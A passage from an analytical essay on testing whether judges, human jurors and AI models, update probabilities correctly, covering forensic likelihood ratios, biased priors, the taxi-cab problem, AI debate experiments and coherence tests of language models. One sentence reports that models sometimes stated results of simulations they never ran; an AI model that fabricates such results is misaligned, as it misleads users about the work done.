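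Suppose, for example, that the employee used the badge at 12:47:31, and the original model treats every second of a ten-hour day as equally likely, whether or not the employee is guilty. Each second then has a probability of 1/36,000, and the exact time has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the model is changed to give a guilty employee an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of using the badge at 12:47:31, no event's probability changes by more than 0.001. But the exact time now has a likelihood ratio of 37, which raises the probability of guilt from 0.336 to 0.95. A change no larger than this could make that second impossible for an innocent employee, which would make guilt certain, or impossible for a guilty one, which would rule guilt out. The probability of guilt therefore ranges from 0 to 1 across all models this close to the original.

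The proof depends on how closeness is defined and how fine the data are. Owhadi and his colleagues measure closeness by the largest difference between two models in the probability of any event, or by whether the models agree on a finite list of averages. They assume the data are continuous, or fine enough that any particular observation is extremely improbable. They say Bayesian methods are robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, because changes much smaller than the probability of every outcome can't greatly alter the conclusions. A network of yes-or-no questions is therefore fairly safe, unless some of its answers are very improbable.

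One response is to use coarser data. If the log gave only the hour, changes of 0.001 could move the likelihood ratio by no more than about 2%. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (2019), Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson develop a general method of this kind, which conditions on the data being close to what the model would generate, not on an exact match. Another response is to limit how much each probability can change relative to its original value. If that limit is 10%, the likelihood ratio can change by a factor of at most 1.22.

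A critic could also reject the altered model because nobody would have singled out 12:47:31 before reading the log. That is a good reason, but it concerns how someone built the model, which closeness to a trusted model doesn't measure. A critic who accepts this reason must therefore have some reason to admit each model beyond its resemblance to a trusted one.

### One expert's number or the spread

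Forensic scientists have had a version of this argument about expert testimony. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that an expert who reports a likelihood ratio should also report how much it varies across all models that meet a stated standard of plausibility. They arrange the sets of assumptions in a lattice, with the strictest at the bottom, and represent the resulting ranges of likelihood ratios as a pyramid that widens as the assumptions weaken.

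In Lund and Iyer's main example, investigators measure the refractive index of ten fragments from a broken window and five fragments found on a suspect. The likelihood ratio depends on how the index varies within a window and between windows. Published data cover 49 places on a single pane and 2,269 pieces of glass. Lund and Iyer accept any distribution that stays within a 95% confidence band around the data. A normal curve and many other shapes fit inside the band, and the choice among them substantially affects the ratio.

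One of Lund and Iyer's distributions has a sudden jump at the average index of the fifteen fragments in the case. The jump makes glass like the suspect's as common as the band allows, which weakens the evidence. By a rough calculation, using a textbook figure for the variation within a window, it lowers the ratio from the low hundreds with the published data to about 16. The jump is built around the case's own evidence, much like the model that singled out 12:47:31. Lund and Iyer concede that an analyst might find it unrealistic, but they include it because someone who has stated a standard of plausibility should consider every distribution that meets it.

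Their other example uses software to score the similarity of simulated fingerprints. In 100,000 comparisons between different fingers, no score exceeded 36. A score of 37 is clearly evidence for a common source, but the data put only an upper limit on how often different fingers would produce it. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. The software's default settings for smoothing the raw scores aren't a neutral choice, since the distributions they produced failed the plausibility test.

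Taroni, Bozza and two colleagues had already rejected attaching a range to a likelihood ratio in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*. They measure a person's degree of belief by offering a choice between a bet that pays if it rains tomorrow and a bet that pays with a known chance. Your probability of rain is the known chance at which you don't mind which bet you get, and there is only one such number. They argue that this probability already expresses your uncertainty and has no true value behind it to estimate, so an expert should give the court a single likelihood ratio. Three of the four also wrote the 2026 defence of subjective priors by Bozza and colleagues.

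Other forensic scientists objected at once. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) accepts the likelihood ratio as the best way to evaluate evidence, but argues that a single number deprives courts of information they need to judge its reliability. It adds that Taroni and his co-authors present choices and opinions as though they were facts or logic. *Rejoinder* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2016) repeats that the probability in the denominator itself expresses the expert's uncertainty.

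Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) replied to Lund and Iyer's proposal in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*. They call Lund and Iyer's warning against simply adopting an expert's likelihood ratio a straw man, because nobody recommends doing that. Jurors hear the expert explain and defend the number, and can then accept, reject or modify it. They agree that experts should test how sensitive a ratio is to its assumptions, but say experts already do. They also say that fitting different curves to one set of data often captures only a small part of the possible variation. That is a fair criticism of the glass example, but it suggests that the range of reasonable ratios is even wider than the example shows.

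Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish one person's probability from a range over several models. Taroni and his co-authors may be right that an expert has only one probability for a match. The range shows how far other reasonable people's answers might lie from the expert's, and isn't anybody's degree of belief. Taroni and his co-authors also see no problem in two people having different probabilities for the same event, so on their own view a critic's single number has no special authority over a judge who started from different beliefs. White's objection to imprecise beliefs doesn't count against the range rule, because the rule doesn't require the judge to have such beliefs.

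### Averaging the models

Averaging avoids wide ranges by giving each model a weight. If M stands for a model and E for the evidence,

P(guilt | E) = Σ P(guilt | E, M) × P(M | E),

where P(M | E) is proportional to P(M) × P(E | M), and P(M) is the prior over models.

Averaging the four models of the office theft shows how much this prior can matter. As before, each witness identifies the employee with probability 0.8 if the employee is guilty and 0.08 if innocent, unless the second witness is repeating the first. One critic gives the four models equal prior weight. Another thinks there is only a 10% chance that the second witness is repeating the first.

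| Model | Probability of guilt | First critic's weight after the evidence | Second critic's weight after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1/100, independent witnesses | 0.336 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Prior 1/10, independent witnesses | 0.847 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Prior 1/100, second repeats first | 0.048 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Prior 1/10, second repeats first | 0.357 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | | 0.33 | 0.58 |

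The models with repetition gain weight because they made the second identification certain once the first witness had spoken. A judge who says 0.60 has a processing gap of 1.13 when measured against the first critic's average, but only 0.08 against the second's. Lund and Iyer point out that different people would choose different weights, so averaging doesn't remove the need to report a range, though the range of averages may well be narrower. For these two critics, the averages range from 0.33 to 0.58, compared with 0.048 to 0.847 for the individual models.

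In the fictional murder trial of Neil and colleagues, the fact-finder initially gives the prosecution's network a prior of 0.8 and the defence's 0.2. After the opening statements, the averaged probability of guilt is 0.96, compared with 0.87 under equal priors and 0.62 with the priors reversed. The cinema recording is then such strong evidence against the prosecution's network that the priors hardly matter. Even a fact-finder who had given that network a prior of 0.99 would end with a probability of guilt of about 0.01.

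The weights are also problematic. Neil and colleagues score the prosecution's network by how probable the facts are if the defendant is guilty, and the defence's by how probable they are if he is innocent. Ordinary model averaging would use each network's overall probability for the facts. They also suggest giving a fact a probability of 1/2 in a network that ignores it. Counting one ignored fact as two would then halve that network's score, even though the case hadn't changed.

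They admit that their approach gives little guidance on choosing the prior over networks. This prior is harder to think about than a prior for guilt, because each network combines many claims about what depends on what and how strongly. As a check, they built one integrated network for the whole case, with the same prior over the two sides' assumptions. It gave a probability of guilt of 0.0028, about nine times the averaged figure of 0.0003. Both figures lead to acquittal, but they differ by 2.2 on the scale a critic would use to measure a judge's processing gap.

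### Doubt from any reasonable starting point

Abrams, in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, builds a range of priors into the criminal standard of proof. On this account, a juror should acquit if someone with a different but reasonable prior would still doubt the defendant's guilt after the same evidence, even if her own probability of guilt passes some threshold. Two jurors who agree on the probability of guilt can therefore disagree about whether the prosecution has proved its case if they disagree about which other priors are reasonable.

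The account depends on a distinction between rational and reasonable priors. A rational prior only has to be coherent, and for almost any evidence some coherent prior leaves guilt in doubt. If rational doubt were enough to acquit, jurors could almost never convict. The juror uses her own judgement to pick out a smaller group of reasonable priors. For example, slightly lower trust in medical testimony would usually be reasonable, while firm belief in a conspiracy theory wouldn't. She can satisfy the presumption of innocence by including in this group a prior that respects it, even if she starts out more suspicious herself.

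Abrams uses this to explain why bare statistics shouldn't convict. Suppose 10,000 people attended a show and only one paid. The probability that a randomly chosen audience member sneaked in is 0.9999. But another juror might reasonably think that this particular defendant would never do so, and the statistics would barely matter to her. A simple calculation supports the claim. Suppose a juror gives the defendant an even chance of having paid, thinks the rest of the crowd's behaviour is no guide to his, and initially considers every rate of gatecrashing among the others equally likely. After she learns that exactly one person paid, her probability of his guilt is still 1/2.

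It is less clear how far the range of reasonable priors should extend. A colleague could be just as sure that the employee in the office theft would never steal. If the range includes priors that treat the accused as exceptionally honest, someone has to set a limit on how honest, or the prosecution could never prove anything.

Adding models makes a judge's probability harder to fault under the range rule, but adding priors makes a conviction harder to justify under Abrams's rule. With the office theft's range of 0.048 to 0.847, a critic can't fault a judge for thinking guilt 80% likely, but can fault the same judge for convicting. If reasonable doubt ends at 0.95 and the lowest reasonable prior is 1/100, a conviction needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 1,881 under every admissible reading. The office theft evidence has a combined ratio of 5 under the least favourable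 reading.

### Who decides which models are reasonable

People can dispute the admissible set just as they disputed the prior. If someone adds a prior of 1/2 to the set for the office theft, the top of the range rises to 0.980, and the judge who said 0.95 is no longer at fault. Abrams grants that the choice of reasonable priors is subjective, but argues that it is no more so than the choice of a single prior. Lund and Iyer also call the standard of plausibility personal. They want the analyst to choose that standard using information available before the case, without looking at the answers it allows. This prevents a critic from shaping the set to condemn or protect a particular judge, but two critics who follow the advice can still choose different sets.

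The objection is right that the dispute doesn't disappear, but what remains is usually easier to resolve. With a combined likelihood ratio of at most 50, the judge's answer of 0.95 is too high unless the prior was above 0.275. People who favour priors of 1/100, 1/10 and 1/4 can all agree that it is too high, so a critic doesn't have to show that 1/100 is the right prior, or even that the set should end at 1/10. An answer of 0.999 would require a prior above 0.95, so someone defending it would have to argue that the employee was almost certainly guilty before anyone had heard the evidence.

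A critic can therefore report the least extreme model that would excuse the judge, and let readers decide whether it is reasonable. Abrams suggests something similar for jurors, who can ask what they would have to assume to doubt, and then whether they would rule that assumption out. Lund and Iyer likewise think it matters more to justify leaving models out than putting them in. Reporting the least extreme model works well when the judge's answer is extreme. It doesn't help much with a judge who said 0.85, just above the top of the range, because a prior of 0.102 would excuse that answer, and nobody could seriously claim that 0.100 is reasonable and 0.102 isn't.

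## Whether a judge's error can be shown when its prior is unknown

Suppose the judge who hears all four items of evidence in the office theft says that guilt is 85% likely, but nobody asked what the judge believed beforehand. A critic can divide the judge's posterior odds by the likelihood ratio to find the prior that would make the answer correct. A probability of 0.85 means odds of 5.67. If the witnesses are independent, the likelihood ratio is 50 and that prior is about 0.10. If the second witness repeated the first, the ratio is 5 and the prior is about 0.53.

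| Chance that the second witness repeats the first | Ratio for all four items | Prior that makes 0.85 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 23.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.53 |

The critic has one equation and two unknowns, the judge's prior and likelihood ratio, which economists call an identification problem. Any likelihood ratio fits the judge's answer if the prior is chosen to match. A judge who started at 0.92 and misread the evidence as favouring innocence by 2 to 1 would still answer 0.85, so the answer doesn't even show whether the judge thought the evidence favoured guilt or innocence. The critic learns even less from a bare verdict of guilty, because the judge's threshold for conviction is also unknown.

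A range of admissible models doesn't solve this problem. The critic can use it to check whether some reasonable model would give 0.85, but not whether the judge was using one.

### A biased judge with an unbiased twin

Learning the judge's prior may not be enough to show an error either. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, studies people who want to be accurate but also want certain things to be true. He proves that, in a natural model of them, each has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone who wants only to be accurate and holds the same beliefs after any signal.

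The formula behind the result appears in a preliminary note, Little (2022), *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*. Let qᵢ be the probability that someone who cared only about accuracy would give to possibility i, and let vᵢ measure how much the judge likes believing it. A judge who trades accuracy against pleasant beliefs settles on

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(vⱼ).

When guilt and innocence are the only possibilities, the motive multiplies the odds of guilt by a constant. Suppose the judge's dislike of the employee multiplies the odds by 11.2. If the judge cared only about accuracy, the prior would be 0.01 and, with a likelihood ratio of 50, the posterior would be 0.336. Because of the dislike, the judge reports 0.10 before the evidence and 0.85 after it. A judge with no feelings about the employee who sincerely started at 0.10 would report the same numbers, and the two judges would continue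 to agree whatever evidence came next. The dislike enters the formula just as a prior does, so nobody can distinguish the dislike from a prior by watching the judge respond to evidence.

Little concludes that comparing how people with different priors or party loyalties respond to information does not help detect motivated reasoning. This conclusion depends on the motive working as it does in the formula. A judge who let the dislike count again with every new item would seem to give each item too much weight. But a critic who noticed this would have to rule out that the judge found the sources unusually reliable.

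Researchers on climate opinion face that difficulty. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) discusses an experiment in which a message about scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have rejected the message because they disliked its conclusion, or they may have wanted the truth and had little confidence in climate scientists. A more credible source could persuade them if the problem is distrust of the scientists, but might not if they dislike the conclusion.

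### How little Bayes' rule forbids

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if experimenters place no restriction on what subjects may think about the experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. Experimenters can make standard updating testable by limiting what subjects could plausibly believe, for instance by generating the information in front of them.

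Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a restriction that Shmaya and Yariv derive for cases where the experimenter knows which signals are possible. The prior must lie in the convex hull of the posteriors, so for a yes-or-no question it must lie between the lowest and the highest posterior. Suppose a judge who puts the probability of guilt at 0.6 is about to learn whether the employee has a receipt, and would raise it to 0.7 on hearing yes and 0.8 on hearing no. No prior or likelihood makes this consistent with Bayes' rule, because a judge who expects to raise the probability in either case should already have raised it. To show the error, the critic needs both posteriors, but a human judge who has heard about the receipt can give only one of them. The critic can get both from an AI judge by running it separately on each version of the case.

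The test fails if the judge thought some third message was possible. Molavi lets the observer see the prior and the whole distribution of posteriors in a large population, but not the signals people received or expected. The observer can then almost never rule out Bayesian updating. Suppose everyone in a large group of jurors starts with a 0.5 probability of guilt, and after the trial a quarter of them say 0.8 and the rest are certain of guilt. They could all be Bayesian, even though it looks like bias that nobody moved towards innocence. Each juror could have thought a third message was possible, one pointing to innocence, which nobody received.

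| | Evidence that leads to 0.8 | Evidence that leads to certainty | Evidence that never turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Innocent | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

These jurors gave a 44% chance to seeing evidence that would have cleared the defendant, and they updated correctly when they saw something else. They may have been badly wrong about what trials are like, but they followed Bayes' rule. Molavi proves that, when there are finitely many possibilities, his observer can show that they broke the rule only if they give a positive probability to something they had earlier given zero.

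### What a Bayesian excuse is worth

These results protect judges from one kind of accusation but weaken the usual defence. If every biased judge has an unbiased twin, describing the twin doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. Little draws this conclusion himself, and it applies to the networks that Jern and colleagues and Cook and Lewandowsky built for people whose beliefs moved apart. *Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence* (2018) makes a similar point about conclusions that people reach by rules of thumb. It gives a criterion for when sound reasoning from some prior would justify such a conclusion, and adds that a conclusion that meets it can still be the biased product of a different prior. Someone who defends the judge's 0.85 as correct for a prior of 0.10 still has to show that the judge had that prior and came by it honestly.

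An excuse is worth more if it could turn out to be false. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, consider a Bayesian who suspects that a message didn't come from the source it claims. If σ gives the stated probabilities of each message, ρ gives the probabilities under some other source, and τ is the degree of trust, the person updates using

τσ + (1 − τ)ρ.

In their example, you get a text asking for money. A family member would send one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. If you trust the message completely, the likelihood ratio for need is 2 in both cases. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the sender is a scammer who always asks for money. The ratio falls only to 1.97 for the family member, but to 1.01 for the acquaintance. A judge who distrusts a source in this way should therefore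 discount its rare messages much more than its common ones, even when the stated ratios are equal. If the judge discounts both equally, this kind of distrust doesn't explain the judge's answer.

Experimenters can also change the motive directly. Little mentions studies in which people randomly assigned to roles in pretrial bargaining or debate tournaments came to believe what suited their role. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups began with different priors, so the role probably caused the difference in belief. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people first give a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. A source that is either always right or always wrong then tells them which side the answer is on. By their own estimate, both kinds of source are equally likely to say "above", so a Bayesian would not trust the source any more or less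 after hearing the message. Someone who trusts the source more when its message favours their political party has made an error whatever their prior, provided the number they gave was sincere.

### The taxi-cab problem

Psychologists argued over this kind of excuse for decades in the case of a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A cab hits someone at night and drives away. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in similar conditions. The textbook probability that the cab was Blue is

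(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41.

Many people answer 0.80. Psychologists called this base-rate neglect because people seem to repeat the witness's accuracy and ignore how rare Blue cabs are.

An answer of 0.80 is correct for someone who has a prior of 0.5 and accepts the likelihood ratio of 4, or for someone who has a prior of 0.15 and gives the witness a ratio of about 23. A prior other than 0.15 could be reasonable, since the share of Blue cabs in the city may differ from their share on that street at night, or among drivers who flee accidents.

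Michael Birnbaum disputed the witness's likelihood ratio of 4 in *Base Rates in Bayesian Inference* (1983). He argued that the textbook answer assumes this ratio doesn't depend on how common each colour is, but that signal detection theory, the standard account of judgements from noisy impressions, implies that it does. A witness who knows that Blue cabs are rare will want a stronger impression of blue before saying "Blue".

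A simple version of the theory gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the witness's impressions of Blue and Green cabs follow two overlapping normal curves of equal width, and the court tested the witness with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. On the street, the witness sets the cutoff for saying "Blue" that makes the fewest mistakes given the real mix of cabs. With the same eyesight, the witness now calls 43% of Blue cabs and 3% of Green cabs "Blue". The likelihood ratio rises to about 14, and the probability that the cab was Blue to 0.71.

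That is still below 0.80, and there is little reason to think that people who said 0.80 had worked out where a witness would set a cutoff. Birnbaum's objection casts doubt on 0.41 as the only correct answer, but it doesn't show that people who gave another answer reasoned correctly.

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum instead changed the story in *The Role of Causality in Judgment under Uncertainty* (2007), so that faded paint makes 20% of Blue cabs look green and 20% of Green cabs look blue. The textbook arithmetic is the same, but people neglected the base rate less. Krynski and Tenenbaum argue that people reason from a causal model and go wrong when they can't tell where a statistic belongs in it. The new version also avoids Birnbaum's objection, because the errors come from the paint and don't depend on how cautious the witness is. An answer of 0.80 is therefore harder to defend in the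 faded-paint version than in the original, though the prior is open to dispute in both.

### Asking the judge for its own numbers

Instead of guessing what a judge assumed, the critic can ask the judge to state a prior, then the probability of the evidence given guilt and given innocence, and finally a posterior. Suppose the judge who said 0.85 reports a prior of 0.10 and a likelihood ratio of 5. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.357 from those figures, so the judge is incoherent, and its answer is 2.32 too high in log-odds.

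A juror's own figures can differ greatly from an expert's. Suppose a laboratory reports a match on a DNA profile that one person in a million has. A juror who starts at 0.10 and trusts the laboratory completely should end up virtually certain that the defendant left the DNA. A juror with the same prior who thinks laboratories wrongly report a match once in every hundred comparisons should use a likelihood ratio of about 100 and end up at 0.92. A critic who applied the ratio of a million to the second juror would find a processing gap of −9.2, even though the juror had only allowed for laboratory error. In *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (2013), William Thompson, Suzanne Kaasa and Tiamoyo Peterson compared mock jurors' judgements of DNA evidence with Bayesian norms based on the jurors' own estimates.

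In *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* (2021), Tamar Shengelia and David Lagnado asked mock jurors about the causal structure of a case as well as about probabilities. They based the case on a real one in England, in which a couple was accused of harming their baby until it emerged that a rare blood disorder had caused the symptoms. Participants saw the evidence one piece at a time, including physical evidence and expert reports, and judged the probabilities of abuse and of the disorder. They generally adjusted their judgments in the right direction but misjudged how much weight the evidence deserved. Differences in their causal models accounted for some of these errors, which a critic who had asked only for probabilities would have blamed on the jurors' arithmetic.

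Experimenters can avoid asking for likelihoods by supplying evidence of known reliability. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Americans reported their beliefs about partisan political claims before and after receiving noisy but informative signals about whether the claims were true. The researchers compared the later beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark. They found little sign that more analytic thinkers were more politically biased, and their later beliefs were closer to the benchmark. This approach assumes that people believe what they are told about the signals. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they weren't completely confident in what they were told.

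Asking the judge has several weaknesses even when the judge is honest.

- The questions have to cover dependence. A judge who thinks the second witness repeated the first can still truthfully say that each identification, taken alone, has a ratio of 10. A critic who multiplies the two will expect an answer 2.30 too high in log-odds and accuse the judge of excessive caution.
- Rounding matters near certainty. A judge who says 0.95 but would have said 0.99 on reflection loses 1.65 in log-odds, more than the weight of the badge record.
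- A judge who gives the numbers after the verdict can choose them to fit, and one who gives them beforehand may reason differently because of the questions.

The larger limitation is that the test does not assess the judge's numbers themselves. A judge who starts at 0.53 because of the employee's haircut, gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 5 and announces 0.85 passes the test. Little's judge who dislikes the employee also passes, because the dislike is already in the stated prior. To object to either judge, the critic has to argue that the prior itself is unreasonable.

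### Debate judges with known starting beliefs

Researchers on AI debate have recently started to record or control what judges believe beforehand. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that people who evaluate AI systems probably already have beliefs about which answers are likely, and that research on overseeing AI has rarely examined the effect of these beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited human judges with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19, and gave AI judges personas that imitated such people. With debate, the AI judges judged 78.5% of the claims correctly and the human judges 70.1%. Sorting people into two groups shows the direction of their prior beliefs but not the strength, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule.

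In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues came closer to measuring a prior. Each human judge chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. Judges with low initial confidence improved about 4 percentage points more than those with high initial confidence, though the difference could easily be chance. Unbiased judges who follow Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern. If a debate has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the truth, a judge who gave the false statement a probability of 0.6 lowers it to 0.33 and changes sides, while a judge who gave it 0.9 lowers it only to 0.75 and doesn't.

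A critic still can't use the ratings to check an individual judge. The ratings aren't probabilities as they stand, because 0 meant "not at all confident", while anyone choosing the likelier of two statements must give it a probability of at least 0.5. The judges also didn't say how strong they thought the arguments were, so a judge who barely changed their view may have been stubborn or may have found both debaters unconvincing.

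Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a starting belief by writing it into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true general belief about the topic went from 91.4% correct before the debate to 93.4% after it. With a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

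By the answer key, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more correct answers than the other two models after starting from a false belief, but this doesn't show that it updates better. The prompt assigned a belief without a number, so each model may have taken it as a different prior. The beliefs of ideal Bayesians can also move apart after the same debate. And a model told to hold a belief may treat this as a part to play. Without any assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate, so the prompt was clearly overriding answers it would otherwise have given. A judge that ignores a good argument may be correctly following instructions about what to believe.

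Debaters can act on a guess about the judge's prior even when a critic cannot establish what that prior is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) identified the views of four AI models on 145 subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge whose character clashed with its view, and let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. The description was false, because the actual judge was instructed to stay objective. The experiment therefore shows how debaters respond to a prior they believe the judge has, but not how a judge with that prior would respond to them.

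## Tests that do not need an agreed prior

A critic who can't establish a judge's prior can still look for reasoning that would be wrong under any prior. The critic can check whether the judge's probabilities are consistent with one another, whether its changes of mind were predictable, whether irrelevant details affect its judgments, and how often it turns out to be right. Each test still relies on some other assumption, and some of those assumptions are just as easy to dispute.

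### Probabilities that have to fit together

Suppose a judge in the office theft gives a probability of 0.85 that the employee took the money and 0.80 that one of the ten key holders did. The employee is a key holder, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Philosophers show what is wrong with such numbers by constructing a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A judge who treats the probabilities as fair prices will pay 0.85 for a ticket worth 1 if the employee is guilty, and will accept 0.80 for a promise to pay 1 if any key holder is guilty. These two trades leave the judge 0.05 short. If the employee is guilty, the two payouts cancel. If another key holder is guilty, the judge loses a further 1, and if no key holder is guilty, neither bet pays out. The judge loses at least 0.05 in every case, and a critic can show this without knowing who took the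 money.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three AI models' forecasts. They tested three rules: that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive events add up to 1, that a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one, and that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked all the related questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

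They conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep a lasting set of beliefs across conversations. That is plausible, but a model that can see its earlier answers can also make the next one fit them, even if it would otherwise have answered differently. If an AI judge rules on each debate in a fresh conversation, the worse result is the more relevant one. The percentages also don't measure the size of the violations. Answers of 0.61 and 0.62 to the same question allow a Dutch book, as do answers of 0.2 and 0.9.

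Other coherence tests check how a model's probabilities change with evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares the actual change in a model's log-odds with the change Bayes' theorem requires. In a typical item, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker adds, "I prefer reading social observers." The actual change is how far this remark moves the model's log-odds between the two authors. The required change is calculated from how probable the model finds the remark from a fan of each author. The paper's Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and required changes over 6,460 such comparisons. The test uses only the model's own probabilities and subtracts its prior log-odds, so it doesn't matter whether the model was right to favour Shakespeare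 at the start.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Moves in the right direction | Slope of actual against required movement | Coherence coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 64% | 0.351 | 0.477 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 68% | 0.329 | 0.595 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 74% | 0.381 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 75% | 0.457 | 0.739 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 74% | 0.390 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 76% | 0.482 | 0.743 |

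Larger models generally scored higher, and the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. But a judge who always moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires would get a perfect coefficient of 1. The slope shows this error, and it was below 1 for every model. With a slope of 0.482, a judge who thought the evidence in the office theft had a likelihood ratio of 50 would typically multiply the odds by only 6.6.

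Imran and colleagues don't know why the models updated too little, though they found that the slope was lower when the evidence was more surprising to the model. Noise in the measured likelihood ratios would also flatten the slope, so the models may have updated more than the measured slope suggests. The study tested only models of up to about 15 billion parameters, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so its results are weak evidence about current AI judges.

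Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They compared each model's probabilities for the animals with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own judgments of what the answers would be for each animal. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' probabilities were far from the Bayesian ones after a few questions, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

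They also invented a protein-classification task and supplied the prior and every likelihood, so there was one correct posterior. Models that reasoned got very close to it when a formula could give the answer. When the answer required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly until it could run code, and then it nearly matched the correct posterior. Without code, models sometimes reported results of simulations they had never run.

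An incoherent judge has made a mistake under any prior, but the incoherence doesn't show which number is wrong. The judge who said 0.85 and 0.80 could fix the contradiction by raising the second number, without changing its answer about the employee. Coherent probabilities can also be absurd, as with the judge who started at 0.53 because of a haircut.

### Changes of mind that nobody should be able to predict

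If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today. A Bayesian's present belief always equals the average of their possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely they think each future is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Martingale tests look for predictable changes in a record of someone's beliefs, and the critic doesn't have to know what evidence caused the changes.

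Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a manuscript they published as an article in 2021, base such a test on two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 1/2. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, because for each step

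expected movement − expected reduction = (2p − 1) × (p − expected next p),

and the last bracket is zero for a martingale. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain has too much movement, and someone who becomes certain with little movement has too little.

The pair applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty warranted. Overreacting to news and neglecting base rates both produce excess movement, while underreaction and strong confirmation bias produce too little movement.

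This test can't detect some errors. When p is 1/2, the first bracket is zero, so the critic can't detect any mistake in updating from there. People who ignore evidence, such as a judge who refuses to look at the alibi receipt, also pass, because their beliefs are what a Bayesian's would be if that evidence had never arrived.

The test also assumes that the person's prior matches the true frequency, as Augenblick and Rabin state when they set up their model. Suppose a judge is 90% confident of a claim and then hears a signal that is right 80% of the time.

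| | Signal supports the claim | Signal opposes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief afterwards | 0.973 | 0.692 |
| Chance of this signal if 90% of such claims are true | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Chance of this signal if 50% of such claims are true | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judge expects their average belief to stay at 0.9, since 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.9. But if only half of such claims are true, the average falls to 0.833. A critic who looked only at the averages would conclude that the judge overreacts to evidence, although every update is correct. The judge's prior was too high for these claims, and the test was supposed to avoid having to assess the prior.

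The reference model in the office theft fails the test for a similar reason. Its probability of guilt went from 0.010 to 0.092, 0.503, 0.835 and 0.336. If the employee turns out to be innocent, the total movement is 0.65. For a Bayesian with a correct prior of 1/100, the expected movement is only 0.0099, so a total of 0.65 or more can occur in at most 1.5% of cases. A critic using the usual 5% standard would reject the claim that this record came from a Bayesian, although it came from applying Bayes' rule four times. Real cases can mislead a critic in the same way, since cases often reach court because their evidence is unusually strong.

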